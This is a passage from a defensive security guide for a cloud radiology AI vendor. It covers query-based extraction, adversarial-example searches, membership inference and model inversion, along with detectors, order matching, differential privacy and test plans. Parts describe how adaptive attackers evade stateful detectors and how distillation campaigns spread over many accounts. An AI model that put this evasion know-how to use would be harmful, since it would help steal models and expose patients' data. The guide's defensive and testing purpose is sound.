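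With a threshold of 0.95 on handwritten digits, PRADA caught two attacks after 120 and 140 queries and a third after 5,560, without false alarms. Detection was harder on traffic signs, where a threshold of 0.90 missed one attack and gave a false alarm in 0.6% of blocks of 50 queries. Raising the threshold to 0.94 caught that attack after 440 queries but caused many false alarms when a harmless caller sent successive photographs of the same sign.

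Most of PRADA's alarms came soon after the attacker switched from real images to artificial ones. A client hospital that uses its own patients' X-rays to copy the model never makes that switch, so PRADA may have nothing to detect. Raj's copy of a gallbladder model also used only real ultrasound frames.

### Near-duplicate images

An attacker looking for an altered scan that fools the model submits many versions of one image. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a defense in which the service keeps a history of each account's queries and compares every new image with the 50 most similar earlier ones. It compares embeddings of the images, so that a slight shift or rotation doesn't make two copies look unrelated. If the average distance to those 50 is too small, the service closes the account. The paper sets the threshold to flag 0.1%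 of ordinary training images.

Detection did not stop either of the two tested attacks outright, because an attacker could always open another account. One attack needed 14,720 queries on average and set off 288 alarms, and the other needed 325,200 and set off 6,377. Both work out to about one alarm every 51 queries, which is close to the fastest possible rate for a method that needs 50 earlier images. An attacker may be able to get 288 free web accounts, but will not get 288 hospital accounts when the example service has only 40.

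Blacklight reacts faster. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, designed it to compare each query with those from all accounts:

1. The service rounds the pixel values, so that very faint changes disappear.
2. It slides a short window along the pixels and hashes the contents at each position, together with a secret value.
3. It keeps 50 of the hashes as the image's fingerprint.
4. It flags the image if more than a set number of those hashes, such as 25, match an earlier fingerprint.

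Blacklight detected all five attacks in its main tests, four of them typically within two to six queries and the fifth within 40. It flagged over 90% of the queries in the first four attacks, and in the fifth about 62% on digits and 64% on traffic signs. Blacklight clears its stored fingerprints every day or two to save space. A radiology vendor with 12,000 queries a day doesn't need to clear them so often, and doing so would help an attacker who is willing to wait.

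Radiology would need its own settings. Blacklight used a longer window for handwritten digits because the images have large black backgrounds, and X-rays often have black borders too. A CT service would have to treat a whole study as one item, since neighbouring slices are naturally near-duplicates.

### Images of the wrong kind

The vendor can also flag images that differ from the scans its model is meant to read. It converts each new image to an embedding, measures its distance from the nearest training images and flags anything further away than, say, 99.9% of ordinary hospital scans. This should catch the photographs of mushrooms and other objects that Shen's team used to copy CheXagent. It will also flag some children's X-rays, unusual implants and the first week's output of a new scanner.

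It is poorly suited to detecting adversarial examples, which attackers keep close to a genuine scan. Chen and colleagues turned to sequences of queries because single inputs had proved difficult to judge.

### Whether the older results hold up

The detection rates above were measured mostly against attackers who did not know about the detector. Attackers who adapt have since defeated several of these methods. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) evaded Blacklight and cite others who had already done so. Earlier researchers had foreseen part of this. Juuti's team estimated that avoiding PRADA would increase the queries needed for one attack on the digits model from 1,600 to at least 15,874. Under a quota of 400 queries a day, that attack would take at least 40 days instead of four, so a detector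 may still be worth running even if attackers can evade it.

The weakness comes partly from comparing images one pair at a time. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) points out that harmless queries sometimes resemble each other by chance, and that an adaptive attacker can stay just outside a fixed threshold. Loosening the threshold to catch that attacker also flags more harmless queries. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) analyses this trade-off mathematically.

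Lee and colleagues try to avoid the trade-off by adding a second test. Their method first groups similar images using a loose threshold, then checks how the model's probabilities change from one image to the next. An attacker chooses each image in response to the last answer, so the answers depend on one another. The researchers expect no such pattern in harmless groups, such as frames from a surveillance camera. Their method caught up to 100% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of at most 6%, compared with 97% and 42% for another recent detector. It also worked against one adaptive attack that had beaten earlier methods.

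The designers ran these tests themselves, and the history of the field suggests waiting for somebody else to attack the method before relying on it. The assumption about harmless images needs checking in radiology, because the model's probabilities would change steadily across daily X-rays of a patient whose pneumonia is clearing. But the method suits a vendor that returns only hard labels, which can run the test on the exact probabilities in its log.

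### Twelve false alarms a day

At 12,000 queries a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces 12 false alerts daily. If each takes 15 minutes to check, an analyst spends three hours a day on them and may stop looking closely after a few weeks.

The number of false alarms depends on both the percentage and the unit it applies to. PRADA's 0.6% applied to blocks of 50 queries. The example service receives 240 such blocks a day, so it would get between one and two false alarms a day. Lee's 6% applies to whole sequences. If the vendor treated each hospital's day as one sequence, the 40 hospitals would produce up to 2.4 false alarms a day, and the rival detector's 42% would produce about 17.

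Counting alerts per account removes most of the noise. A hospital that sends 300 studies a day should set off an average of 0.3 false alerts a day. The table shows how often at least one of the 40 accounts would reach a given number of false alerts in a day, if false alerts were independent.

| Alerts from one account in a day | How often it would happen by chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | Most days, at several hospitals |
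| 3 | About once a week |
| 5 | About once in four years |

An intruder who used the 100 queries left in a hospital's quota to search for an altered scan would set off 90 alerts if the detector caught 90% of those queries. A threshold of five alerts would catch the search on its first day.

In practice, false alerts cluster rather than occur independently when a PACS sends a raw and a processed copy of every X-ray, or when a radiographer repeats a blurred image. The vendor should run the detector silently at each hospital for about a month to find these patterns before setting the threshold.

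### Matching queries to examinations

A radiology service can check each query against the hospital's record of examination orders, since a legitimate clinical query normally begins with a doctor's order. Most online services can't make such a check. None of the detectors above uses order records, because they were designed for services where callers may submit any image they like.

The gateway inside the hospital is the natural place for the check:

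1. A doctor orders a chest X-ray, and the hospital's radiology information system gives the order a number.
2. The X-ray machine receives the order from a worklist and writes its number into the image's DICOM header.
3. When the image reaches the gateway, the gateway looks up the order. It checks that the examination has taken place, that it was a chest X-ray, and that the number of images is plausible.
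4. The gateway signs a short statement containing a code for the order, the time and a hash of the pixels it is about to send.
5. The endpoint checks the signature and the hash, and accepts each statement once.

The order number can stay inside the hospital, because the vendor needs only the code. Any image processing has to happen before step 4, or the hash won't match.

Checking queries against imaging orders exposes synthetic images because nobody ordered them. An attacker who wants to try 500 altered versions of one X-ray needs 500 orders, or one order with an implausible number of images. The check also catches misuse that stays within the quota. If a hospital has 300 orders and a quota of 400 queries, an intruder can't use the 100 spare queries unnoticed because no orders match them.

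It produces false alarms of its own. Trauma teams may X-ray an unidentified patient before anyone enters the order, and orders get cancelled, merged or corrected. If 2% of genuine studies arrived without a matching order, the example service would get 240 false alarms a day. Most should clear if the gateway checks again an hour later, so it makes sense to answer urgent scans first and match them to orders afterwards.

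Research is an exception. A team testing the model on ten-year-old X-rays has no current orders, so it needs the same separate account and fixed list of studies as any other batch job.

The serious failure occurs when a hospital is compromised. Someone who controls the information system can create orders, and someone who controls the PACS may be able to attach an altered image to a real order. The gateway would then sign the attacker's queries. Checking the vendor's query count each night against an independent source gives some protection. If the hospital billed for 290 chest X-rays and the vendor answered 390 queries, one of the two records is wrong. This check would not detect an attacker who replaces genuine images instead of adding new ones, or a hospital that keeps the answers about its real patients to train a copy of the model.

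### Why one membership query looks ordinary

In the simplest membership test, the attacker sends one unaltered X-ray and reads one answer. PRADA needs more than 100 distances, Chen's method needs 50 earlier images and Blacklight needs at least one similar earlier image, so none of them can detect an attack from a single query. A check for unfamiliar images doesn't help either, because an X-ray from the training data is the kind of scan it is designed to accept.

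Checking that each query matches a current imaging order works better here than any detector, because the attacker usually has an old scan of the target, which has no current order. But the check fails to protect a patient if the attacker controls the hospital's systems, or if the patient is having a new X-ray there, since the attack can also work with a newer scan.

The vendor can also compare each query with fingerprints of its own training images. A match would be suspicious unless it came from a hospital that had supplied the data. The service must not visibly react to a match, because if it refused every matching scan, an attacker would learn from the refusal that the patient was in the training set.

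### Copying spread over many accounts

Developers' disclosures about coordinated copying mostly concern large language models. They call this copying distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. According to Lawfare, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said in February 2026 that they had been targets, and Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detailed account, attributing more than 16 million exchanges to three Chinese laboratories that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, few enough that many accounts could have passed for ordinary customers. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, and replaced accounts as Anthropic closed them.

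A single request often looked harmless, but the accounts could be identified as a group by their shared payment methods, coordinated timing and near-identical requests aimed at the same narrow skills. Anthropic also saw one laboratory redirect nearly half its traffic to a new model within 24 hours of its release.

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*… (2026). It names six companies and describes traffic spread over several cloud providers and resellers so that none of them would see the whole campaign. A White House memo had made a similar accusation about proxy accounts in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The advisory is not fully independent confirmation, because it draws partly on the industry's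 own disclosures, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The agencies recommend watching for accounts that use far more than their subscription suggests, and for new accounts that start at maximum use. SecureWorld adds similar registration details. All of these signs apply readily to radiology. A phone call is warranted if a clinic that bought a service for 30 studies a day sends 400, or if a customer's volume jumps on the day a new model version appears.

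A radiology vendor can also control who gets an account much more easily than Anthropic can, because it sells by contract to organisations it can visit. An attacker couldn't create 20,000 accounts and would more realistically use a handful of stolen or dishonest ones. Detectors such as PRADA analyse one caller at a time, so if an attacker split the copying evenly over ten accounts, each analysis would cover only a tenth of it. The vendor should therefore compare fingerprints and embeddings across all 40 hospitals.

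Some links between accounts have innocent explanations. Hospitals in one group share a billing address, and two hospitals may submit the same X-ray when a patient moves between them.

### What to do after an alert

Blacklight considers three responses to a detected query. Banning the account heavily penalizes a user flagged by mistake, and an attacker with spare accounts can continue. Misleading answers take effort to design. Blacklight favors refusing each detected query and leaving the account open, which reduced the success rate of persistent attackers to zero in its tests. Refusal works only when the detector catches nearly all of an attack's queries. Chen's detector flags fewer than 2% of them because it clears the account's history after each alarm, and persistent attackers succeeded against it at least 78% of the time.

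The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to users suspected of copying a model. SecureWorld reports that the account holder would not be told, and notes that legitimate heavy users may now wonder whether they are getting worse answers. In radiology, if a hospital set off a false alarm, a patient could get a worse answer without the hospital knowing, whereas a refused scan would at least appear as "not analysed".

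A graded response keeps the harm from a false alarm small until the evidence is strong.

| Evidence | Response | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|
| A few similar images, all with matching orders | Slow the account and check the log that day | Some results arrive a little later |
| Repeated or unusual images without orders | Hold those queries for review and answer the rest | Radiologists read the held scans unaided |
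| A long run of altered images, or a hospital that says it didn't send them | Revoke the machine's credential | The hospital loses AI results from that machine |
| Confirmed misuse | Notify the hospitals affected | None directly |

The service can slow queries automatically. Cutting the example hospital's refill rate from two tokens a minute to one still leaves enough for its busiest hour, but an attacker could use up the daily quota of 400 in under seven hours, so an analyst has to look at the alert the same day.

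The gateway should hold a clinical query only for a limited time, because clinicians can't wait overnight for a triage alert. When the limit expires, the gateway should mark the scan as not analysed. Research and trial queries can wait until the review is finished.

Before revoking a credential, the vendor should phone someone it already knows at the hospital, because an intruder may be reading the hospital's email. If nobody answers and queries are still arriving, the vendor should cut off only the machine sending them and keep calling. Chen and colleagues suggest waiting for a random number of further queries before closing an account, so that the attacker can't tell which query set off the alarm. That makes sense for a trial account, but on a clinical account the delay would give the attacker more answers, and the hospital needs to know at once.

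The notice should list the credential, the times, the studies and the fields that the service returned. Other hospitals may need a notice too. If the log shows that repeated queries led to a successfully altered scan, that scan could work at all 40 hospitals until the vendor changes the model. If the queries look like membership tests, the patients whose scans trained the model are at risk, so the vendor also has to tell the hospitals that supplied those scans.

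## Training a model whose answers reveal less

Quotas and detectors can't stop a membership test that takes one ordinary query from a valid account. Rounding the probabilities or returning only labels weakens the test, but neither helps if someone steals the model file. The vendor can also train the model to depend less on any one patient's data.

### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy compares two training runs. One uses a dataset D, and the other uses D′, which is the same except that one record is missing. Training involves random choices, so either run could produce many different models. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024), in *Private, fair and accurate*, give the standard definition. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible models,

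Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. If ε and δ were both zero, the two runs would be equally likely to produce any given model, so the model could not have learned anything from the record. A smaller ε means stronger protection. With ε = 1, including the record can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ. Researchers usually set δ to about one divided by the number of records, which would be 0.00001 for the example service's 100,000 images.

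### Clipping, noise and accounting

In ordinary training, the program calculates a gradient for each image in a small batch. This gradient shows how to change the model's parameters to lower the loss on that image. The program averages the gradients and adjusts the parameters accordingly. Private training adds three things, which are clipping, noise and a running total:

1. The program picks a batch at random, giving every image the same small chance of selection.
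2. It calculates each image's gradient separately.
3. It clips any gradient longer than a threshold C to length C. With C = 1.5, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.9, 1.2).
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C, and divides by the batch size.
5. It updates the parameters and adds the privacy cost of this step to the total.

With clipping, one image can shift the sum of gradients by at most C, and the noise makes a shift of that size hard to detect. Unusual X-rays tend to have large gradients, so clipping most affects the records that are easiest to detect.

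The total privacy loss has to account for every training step. Tayebi Arasteh's team trained a chest X-ray model for 150 passes through 153,502 images, in batches averaging 128, which comes to about 180,000 steps. The team set the noise level in advance so that the total would reach the intended ε at the last step. It also had to replace batch normalisation, a common network component that mixes information between the images in a batch.

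A vendor therefore can't add this protection to a finished model without retraining it. Privacy loss also adds up across versions. If the vendor releases five models trained on the same patients, each with ε = 1, the guarantee against an attacker who compares all five weakens to ε = 5.

### How ε limits a membership test

Suppose an attacker examines the model and decides whether a record was in the training data. Let S be the set of models that would make this attacker answer "member". If the record was in the data, the probability that training produces a model in S is the attack's true-positive rate (TPR). If it was not, that probability is the false-positive rate (FPR). Putting these into the definition gives:

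TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

The table shows this limit at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, with δ = 0.00001. The last column shows how far a positive result could raise a prior probability of 10%.

| ε | Highest possible TPR | Highest probability of membership |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.14% | 13% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 23% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 69% |
| 5 | 15% | 94% |
| 8 | 100% | 99% |

At ε = 8 the formula gives 298%, and a bound above 100% doesn't limit what an attacker could do. The same is true for any ε above about 6.9 at this false-positive rate.

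The limit applies to LiRA, RMIA and attacks not yet invented, however many queries they use. It also holds if someone steals the model file or extracts a copy of the model, because the extracted copy can't contain more information about a patient than the original.

The formula gives a looser limit than necessary for the training method described above. A full calculation traces how the true-positive rate changes with the false-positive rate instead of relying on a single ε. If the whole training run behaved like a single addition of Gaussian noise with ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001, the highest true-positive rate would be about 8%. Knolle and colleagues used the full curve to calculate the limits in their audit. Because ε = 8 alone guarantees almost no protection, a vendor that advertises it should also publish the curve.

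### Protecting a patient with several scans

Most published privacy guarantees cover one record, but patients often have several. In the chest X-ray data that Tayebi Arasteh's team used, 45,016 patients contributed 193,311 images, and the guarantee applied to each image separately.

The factor e^ε applies once for each image removed, so a guarantee of ε = 1 per image weakens to ε = 3 for a patient with three images. The highest possible true-positive rate then rises from 0.27% to about 2%. With eight images, the formula no longer guarantees any protection. Patients in the example service have just over three images each on average, and the sickest probably have many more.

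Knolle's audit tested record-level privacy on electrocardiograms from PTB-XL, where most patients have one record, and on mammograms from EMBED, where patients average more than 18. The team trained 200 models at different levels of privacy and measured each patient's exposure as in its main audit. Lowering ε reduced the risk for all patients. In most cases no patient's risk exceeded the record-level limit, even though many patients had several records. At ε = 1, however, the attack's AUC exceeded that limit for some patients. This doesn't contradict the mathematics, because the limit applied to single records, but it shows that the difference between protecting a record and protecting a patient matters in practice.

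The experiment is less useful for judging how much accuracy is lost to differential privacy. Without it, the team's networks reached diagnostic AUCs of 0.916 on the electrocardiograms and 0.936 on the mammograms. The team tuned the private models only for ε = 100 and says that tuning them separately for each ε would probably have improved them. The results at small ε may therefore overstate how much accuracy has to be lost.

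In their memorisation study, Knolle and colleagues compared per-record and per-patient protection using electrocardiograms. With ε = 1 per record, training on a patient's earlier records still significantly changed the predictions for a substantial share of later ones. With per-patient protection, it affected at most two later records in one dataset, even at ε = 1,000, and none in a larger one.

They achieved this by keeping only the latest training record from each patient, so some of the accuracy lost in the study comes from having less data. The example service would lose 70,000 of its 100,000 images that way. A vendor could instead keep every image and clip each patient's combined gradient. Either method needs reliable patient IDs, because someone who appears under two IDs counts as two people. Similarities between relatives can also weaken the protection.

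In the same study, when a patient returned with a new condition, models trained on that patient's earlier records were significantly more likely to miss it than models trained without them. The number of extra missed diagnoses was modest, and the researchers simulated the deployment. But the finding matters clinically to a hospital that supplies training data and then uses the model, because it will see many of the same patients again.

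### The cost on chest X-rays

Knolle told Physics World (2026) that hospitals and clinics have not widely adopted tools for differential privacy. Concern about accuracy is a likely reason.

The 2024 chest X-ray model had an average AUC of 0.897 without privacy protection, 0.874 with ε = 7.89 and 0.831 with ε = 0.29. At ε = 7.89, the drop was largest for congestion (0.038) and smallest for fluid around the right lung (0.016). AUC fell most for findings that were already hard to recognise, and the number of examples of a finding had almost no effect on the drop. The vendor should therefore measure the effect on each finding separately, since an average can hide a serious drop on a difficult one.

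How well a model performs after private training depends heavily on what it learned beforehand. In *The role of self-supervised pretraining in differentially private medical image analysis*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) compared three starting points on five chest X-ray collections. One model was pretrained to recognise findings on X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. The other two were pretrained on everyday photographs, one with labels (ImageNet) and one without (DINOv3). The table shows average AUCs with ε below 1.

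| Collection | No privacy | Started from MIMIC-CXR | Started from DINOv3 | Started from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR | 0.928 | 0.894 | 0.795 | 0.714 |
| PadChest | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.756 | 0.745 |
| UKA-CXR | 0.888 | 0.844 | 0.791 | 0.741 |
| CheXpert | 0.823 | 0.771 | 0.692 | 0.680 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.777 | 0.744 | 0.631 | 0.610 |

Starting from MIMIC-CXR kept the loss between 0.03 and 0.06, compared with 0.14 to 0.21 for ImageNet. For three of the collections, the paper's text gives a smaller loss than its table supports. Relaxing ε to between 3 and 10 raised the AUC of the MIMIC-CXR versions by at most 0.02. A vendor that has accepted a loss of this size from private training therefore has little reason to choose the weaker privacy guarantee.

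Even the smaller loss could matter to patients. On CheXpert, average sensitivity fell from 78.3% to 71.5% with the MIMIC-CXR start. If sensitivity for pneumonia fell by the same 6.8 percentage points in the example service, and 600 of its 12,000 daily studies showed pneumonia, the model would miss about 41 more cases a day.

The privacy guarantee covers only the data used in private training. The best starting point is a model pretrained on MIMIC-CXR, but the guarantee doesn't protect the patients in that dataset, so an attacker could still test whether one of them was in the pretraining data. A vendor that starts from its own older, non-private model would leave its own patients exposed to the same test.

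The evidence on fairness is mixed. In 2024, Tayebi Arasteh's team found that private training did little to widen gaps between patient groups, except at very small ε. In the 2026 experiments, differences between the sexes mostly stayed small, but age differences depended on the starting point. On PadChest, sensitivity differed between age groups by 0.1 percentage points without private training. With private training, the difference stayed below one point with the MIMIC-CXR start but reached 19.5 points with DINOv3. This is hard to reconcile with the 2026 paper's conclusion that privacy can enlarge existing age gaps in sensitivity but doesn't create new ones.

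The largest age gap in AUC, 0.122 on VinDr-CXR, is weaker evidence because that test set had only 69 images from patients over 70, and only four of those images showed fluid around the lungs.

### Very large values of ε

In *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* (2024), Ziller, Mueller and colleagues asked how much privacy protection is needed if the only goal is to prevent image reconstruction. Their attacker controls the central server in federated learning, so it can choose the network that hospitals train and read the gradients they send back. By adding two layers to the front of the network and making hospitals process one image at a time, the attacker can calculate each image exactly from its gradients.

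The attack recovered nearly every image from models trained without privacy protection. With noise, it recovered no image with an SSIM above 0.80, the threshold for success, even when ε was a billion for the skin and liver images and a trillion for RadImageNet, a large collection of medical images. At those values, the models performed about as well as non-private ones. With still less noise, at an ε of a million billion, the protection began to fail, and the attack recovered 39% of the liver images with an SSIM of at least 0.90. The classification scores below run from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect, and the overlaps compare the model's outline with the correct one.

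| Task | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | ε of a billion (a trillion for RadImageNet) | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet, classification | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Skin photographs, classification | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Liver on CT, overlap | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Liver tumour on CT, overlap | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

The skin and liver datasets were small, and none of the models were pretrained. At ε = 8, the liver tumour model was useless. A vendor with only a few hundred scans of a rare disease may be unable to build a usable product with strong privacy protection.

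An ε of a billion is worthless as a mathematical guarantee. The protection has only been observed against one powerful attack, and a better attack might get past it. Ziller's team warns against treating the result as permission to use any ε, but argues that a little noise is better than none because it reduces accuracy so little.

That advice suits a vendor that trains its model across several hospitals, where someone could tamper with the server. It is less relevant to a cloud endpoint, because callers never see the gradients. They can still attempt membership inference, and a very large ε guarantees nothing against that. Ziller's team considered such attacks to have very little practical relevance, because the attacker must already have the patient's record. Two of its members, Georgios Kaissis and Daniel Rueckert, later worked on the 2026 audit, which presents the threat as more serious.

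### Simpler models and shorter training

Some protection has almost no downside. Askari and Golnari used public encoders to turn X-rays into embeddings and trained only a small final stage to recognise findings. This stage was either a single linear layer or a network with a hidden layer of 8, 64 or 512 units. These results are for CheXpert, using RAD-DINO, an encoder made for radiology.

| Final stage | Passes through the data | Diagnostic AUC | Attack AUC | Members found at 0.1% FPR | Patients with attack AUC of 0.9 or more |
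|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30 | 0.779 | 0.694 | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| 8 units | 30 | 0.665 | 0.552 | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 64 units | 30 | 0.765 | 0.689 | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| 512 units | 5 | 0.770 | 0.694 | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| 512 units | 30 | 0.770 | 0.907 | 12.6% | 59.3% |

The last two rows describe the same network. The 25 extra passes did not improve its diagnoses, but they raised the share of highly exposed patients from 2.9% to 59.3%. Among the example service's 30,000 training patients, that would be an increase from about 870 people to about 17,800. With a different encoder and dataset, however, shorter training lowered the diagnostic AUC by about 0.02.

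The linear stage also leaks much less than the fully trained 512-unit network, but because it is a single layer on an unchanged public encoder, an attacker could copy it almost exactly with about 769 precise answers. A privacy test wouldn't reveal this weakness. A 512-unit network with short training gives similar privacy and is harder to copy exactly.

Removing demographic information from the embeddings did not weaken the attack. After Askari and Golnari erased the information about age, sex and race that a linear model could extract, the attack's AUC against the fully trained 512-unit network went from 0.907 to 0.913. The patients most vulnerable to the attack tended to have unusual scans or several findings.

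RAD-DINO's training data included CheXpert images, so these figures may be higher than for an encoder not trained on them. The researchers did not test models whose encoder also changes during training. Unlike differential privacy, a simpler model or shorter training gives no guarantee to the patients who remain exposed.

Short training and coarse answers may be enough for a model trained on general chest X-rays, where membership in the training data reveals little about a patient. If all the patients came from a tuberculosis clinic, the case for patient-level differential privacy with ε near 1 is much stronger, even if the model loses some accuracy.

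### Defences against model inversion

Other training methods aim only to stop model inversion. NegLS suppresses the gradients that an attacker follows towards a reconstruction, and Trap-MID plants a trapdoor in the model to mislead the attacker's search. Both did well in published tests, but *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* attributes much of that success to attackers who never changed their settings.

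The researchers kept the same image generator but changed the attack's loss function and made its initial steps ten times larger. On one collection of faces, these changes raised the share of reconstructions that a second model matched to the right person from 10.5% to 69.2% against NegLS and from 40.1% to 87.3% against Trap-MID. The Trap-MID result was higher than the 82.3% the standard attack achieved against a model with no defence. On a second collection, the share against NegLS rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%.

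The results also suggest a trade-off between limiting leakage and resisting adversarial examples. Once the researchers had adapted the attacks, models that were harder to fool generally leaked more, probably because they rely on features people can see, such as the eyes and nose, which an attacker also needs to reconstruct a face. One model deliberately made easy to fool leaked very little, but it would be too vulnerable to deploy. It is not yet known whether a practical defence can avoid this trade-off.

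How much an adversarially trained model appears to leak also depends on which second model is used to evaluate the reconstructed pictures. The usual second model recognised 43.0% of the reconstructions from one adversarially trained model, while a second model that was itself adversarially trained recognised 90.1% of the same pictures.

All these experiments used faces and gave the attacker the model's parameters. A caller to a radiology endpoint doesn't have the parameters, and a class such as pneumonia covers many patients, so the percentages don't apply to radiology. The trade-off matters more for a vendor that uses adversarial training to protect a triage tool, especially one with classes that contain only a few patients. Differential privacy wouldn't stop an attacker from reconstructing a typical pneumonia, because it limits what the model learns from one record or patient, not what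 it learns from thousands. A vendor considering a defence made specifically for inversion should look for tests against attackers who adapted to it.

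## Testing the service and meeting legal duties

A vendor should test its controls before the first release and after each model update. Most tests should run on a separate copy of its system, with the same settings as the live service, invented accounts, and scans that the vendor is allowed to use for testing. The vendor needs written permission from the cloud host, and from a hospital if a test involves its gateway. The permission should list the addresses and dates and name someone who can stop the test.

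The tests that take the least effort come first, because measuring how much a quota slows an attacker is pointless if the attacker can reach the model without logging in. The limits below are judgements for the example service, not legal standards.

| Test | Repeat after | Stop the release if |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Any change to software or settings | Any request gets an answer it should not |
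| Quota under load | The same, and any added server | An account gets over 1% more answers than its quota, or a refused scan looks like a negative result |
| Membership audit | Any retraining | More than 1% of training patients have an attack AUC above 0.9 |
| Extraction and inversion | Any retraining or new output field | Under 1,000 answers reproduce the model almost exactly, or reconstructions match training patients better than other patients |
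| Alert drill | Any change to the detector, and every three months | The service answers more than 20 altered copies of one scan, or nobody looks at the alert that day |

### Access and quotas

With 40 hospitals, there are 1,560 ways to pair one hospital's credential with another hospital's study. A script can try every pair with each kind of request, such as fetching a report or a heat map. It should also send requests with no credential, with an expired one, and with a revoked one, and measure how long a credential keeps working after it is revoked.

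To test whether the service checks who owns a study, testers must request studies that exist, because the service replies "not found" to an invented study number either way. Testing only the API gateway can also give misleading results, so testers should send the same requests directly to the model server and the image server, from both inside and outside the cloud network.

The quota test uses several machines on one account at the same time. If ten servers each keep their own count, an account with a quota of 400 can collect 4,000 answers. A test from a single machine may miss this because all its requests reach the same server. If all 40 hospitals had their busiest hour at once, they would send 40 queries a minute. Testers should run twice that load while one account floods the service, and measure how long the other hospitals wait. They should also switch off the database that holds the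 counts, because some services answer every query when it fails.

### Auditing membership patient by patient

The membership audit takes the most computation. The vendor repeats the Knolle team's patient-level audit on its own training data, once with the answers a caller would see and once with the full probabilities. The second run measures the risk if somebody steals the model file.

An average attack AUC would hide the patients most at risk. If 300 of the 30,000 training patients had an attack AUC of 0.99 and everyone else had 0.50, the average would be 0.505. Testing with a weak attack also makes the service look safer than it is, particularly if the attack applies the same loss threshold to every patient.

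A limit of zero exposed patients would stop nearly every release, since Knolle's team found exposed patients in all seven of its datasets. The 1% limit allows up to 300 exposed patients in the example service, which is tolerable only because knowing that someone was in the training data reveals so little about them. The limit should be zero for a model trained only on a tuberculosis clinic's patients, because membership would reveal that someone had been a patient there.

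Chance produces some high scores too. With 200 reference models, each image has about 100 scores from models that trained on it and 100 from models that did not, so an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04. Even if the model leaked nothing, the highest AUC among 100,000 images would be around 0.67. The vendor should therefore retest the highest-scoring patients with fresh models before acting on their scores.

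One hundred scores are also too few to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1% directly. Jälkö and colleagues suggest that a per-record AUC calculated from fitted bell curves is a more stable measure, but warn that it may miss rare leaks.

Auditors often save computing by pooling the scores of all records. In the Jälkö team's experiments, this overstated the average detection rate. The team corrected it by subtracting from each score the mean score from models trained without that record, then dividing by the standard deviation of those scores. Every record then has about the same false-positive rate. With only 64 models, the corrected average came close to a reference value calculated from 4,096 models. Auditors can use this method to compare two versions of a model with little computing, but they can't use it to approve a release because the result is still an average.

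If the vendor used differential privacy, the audit can also catch mistakes in the training code. With ε = 1 per patient, no attack can have an AUC above about 0.73, ignoring the small allowance δ. An AUC of 0.85, confirmed by retesting, means the model lacks the promised protection.

### Trying to copy the model and reconstruct scans

In the extraction trial, testers use a test copy of the service to collect as many answers as one account could get in a chosen period, such as 12,000 for 30 days at the quota, without waiting that long. They use the answers to train replicas from several public networks, then compare the best replica with the product and with the best open model.

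If the open model is right on 75% of test scans, the product on 90% and the copy on 84%, using the product's answers has closed 60% of the gap between the open model and the product. How much copying to accept is a business decision, unless the copy agrees almost perfectly with the product after fewer than 1,000 answers, which suggests that the attacker can solve for the model's last layer. Repeating the trial with fewer output fields is more useful than setting a limit, because it shows how much each field helps a copier. A test set of 2,000 scans keeps the margin of error to about two percentage points. Testers who use only everyday photographs as queries will probably underestimate the risk from a customer with real X-rays.

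The inversion trial needs a comparison model trained without a chosen group of patients. Testers run the same attack on both models. If the images recovered from the product are no closer to those patients' scans than the images from the comparison model, the product's images show a generic chest. Testers should run this comparison first within the query quota and then, as a worst case, with access to the model's parameters.

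Software can do part of this work. *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*, published in September 2025 for military use, describes a tool that attacks an image classifier repeatedly and has a vision-language model describe the reconstructed pictures. It then calculates four percentages:

- Quality loss is the share of pictures that a second classifier assigns to the right class.
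- Feature loss is how often the written descriptions point to the right class.
- Label loss is how often a vision-language model picks the right class from the pictures themselves.
- Model stealing loss is the accuracy, on the original training images, of a copy trained with the help of the reconstructions.

The tool averages the four and rates the model as low risk below 55%, medium up to 65% and high above that. On ten classes of everyday objects and animals, three common network designs scored 69%, 64% and 56%. Making 100 pictures per class instead of 10 hardly changed the results, so a vendor could use the smaller number. But the longest run of one attack, which took 48 hours, produced higher losses than the shorter runs, so a quick test may understate the risk.

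The average of the four measures can mislead. In a test on five classes of military vehicle, quality loss was 100%, but the other three measures were between 15% and 26%, so the average was 41% and the model was rated low risk. The researchers attributed the 100% to the attack's method, which keeps only pictures that the target model already classifies correctly. The low rating may well have been right in this case, but averaging could hide a serious result in another.

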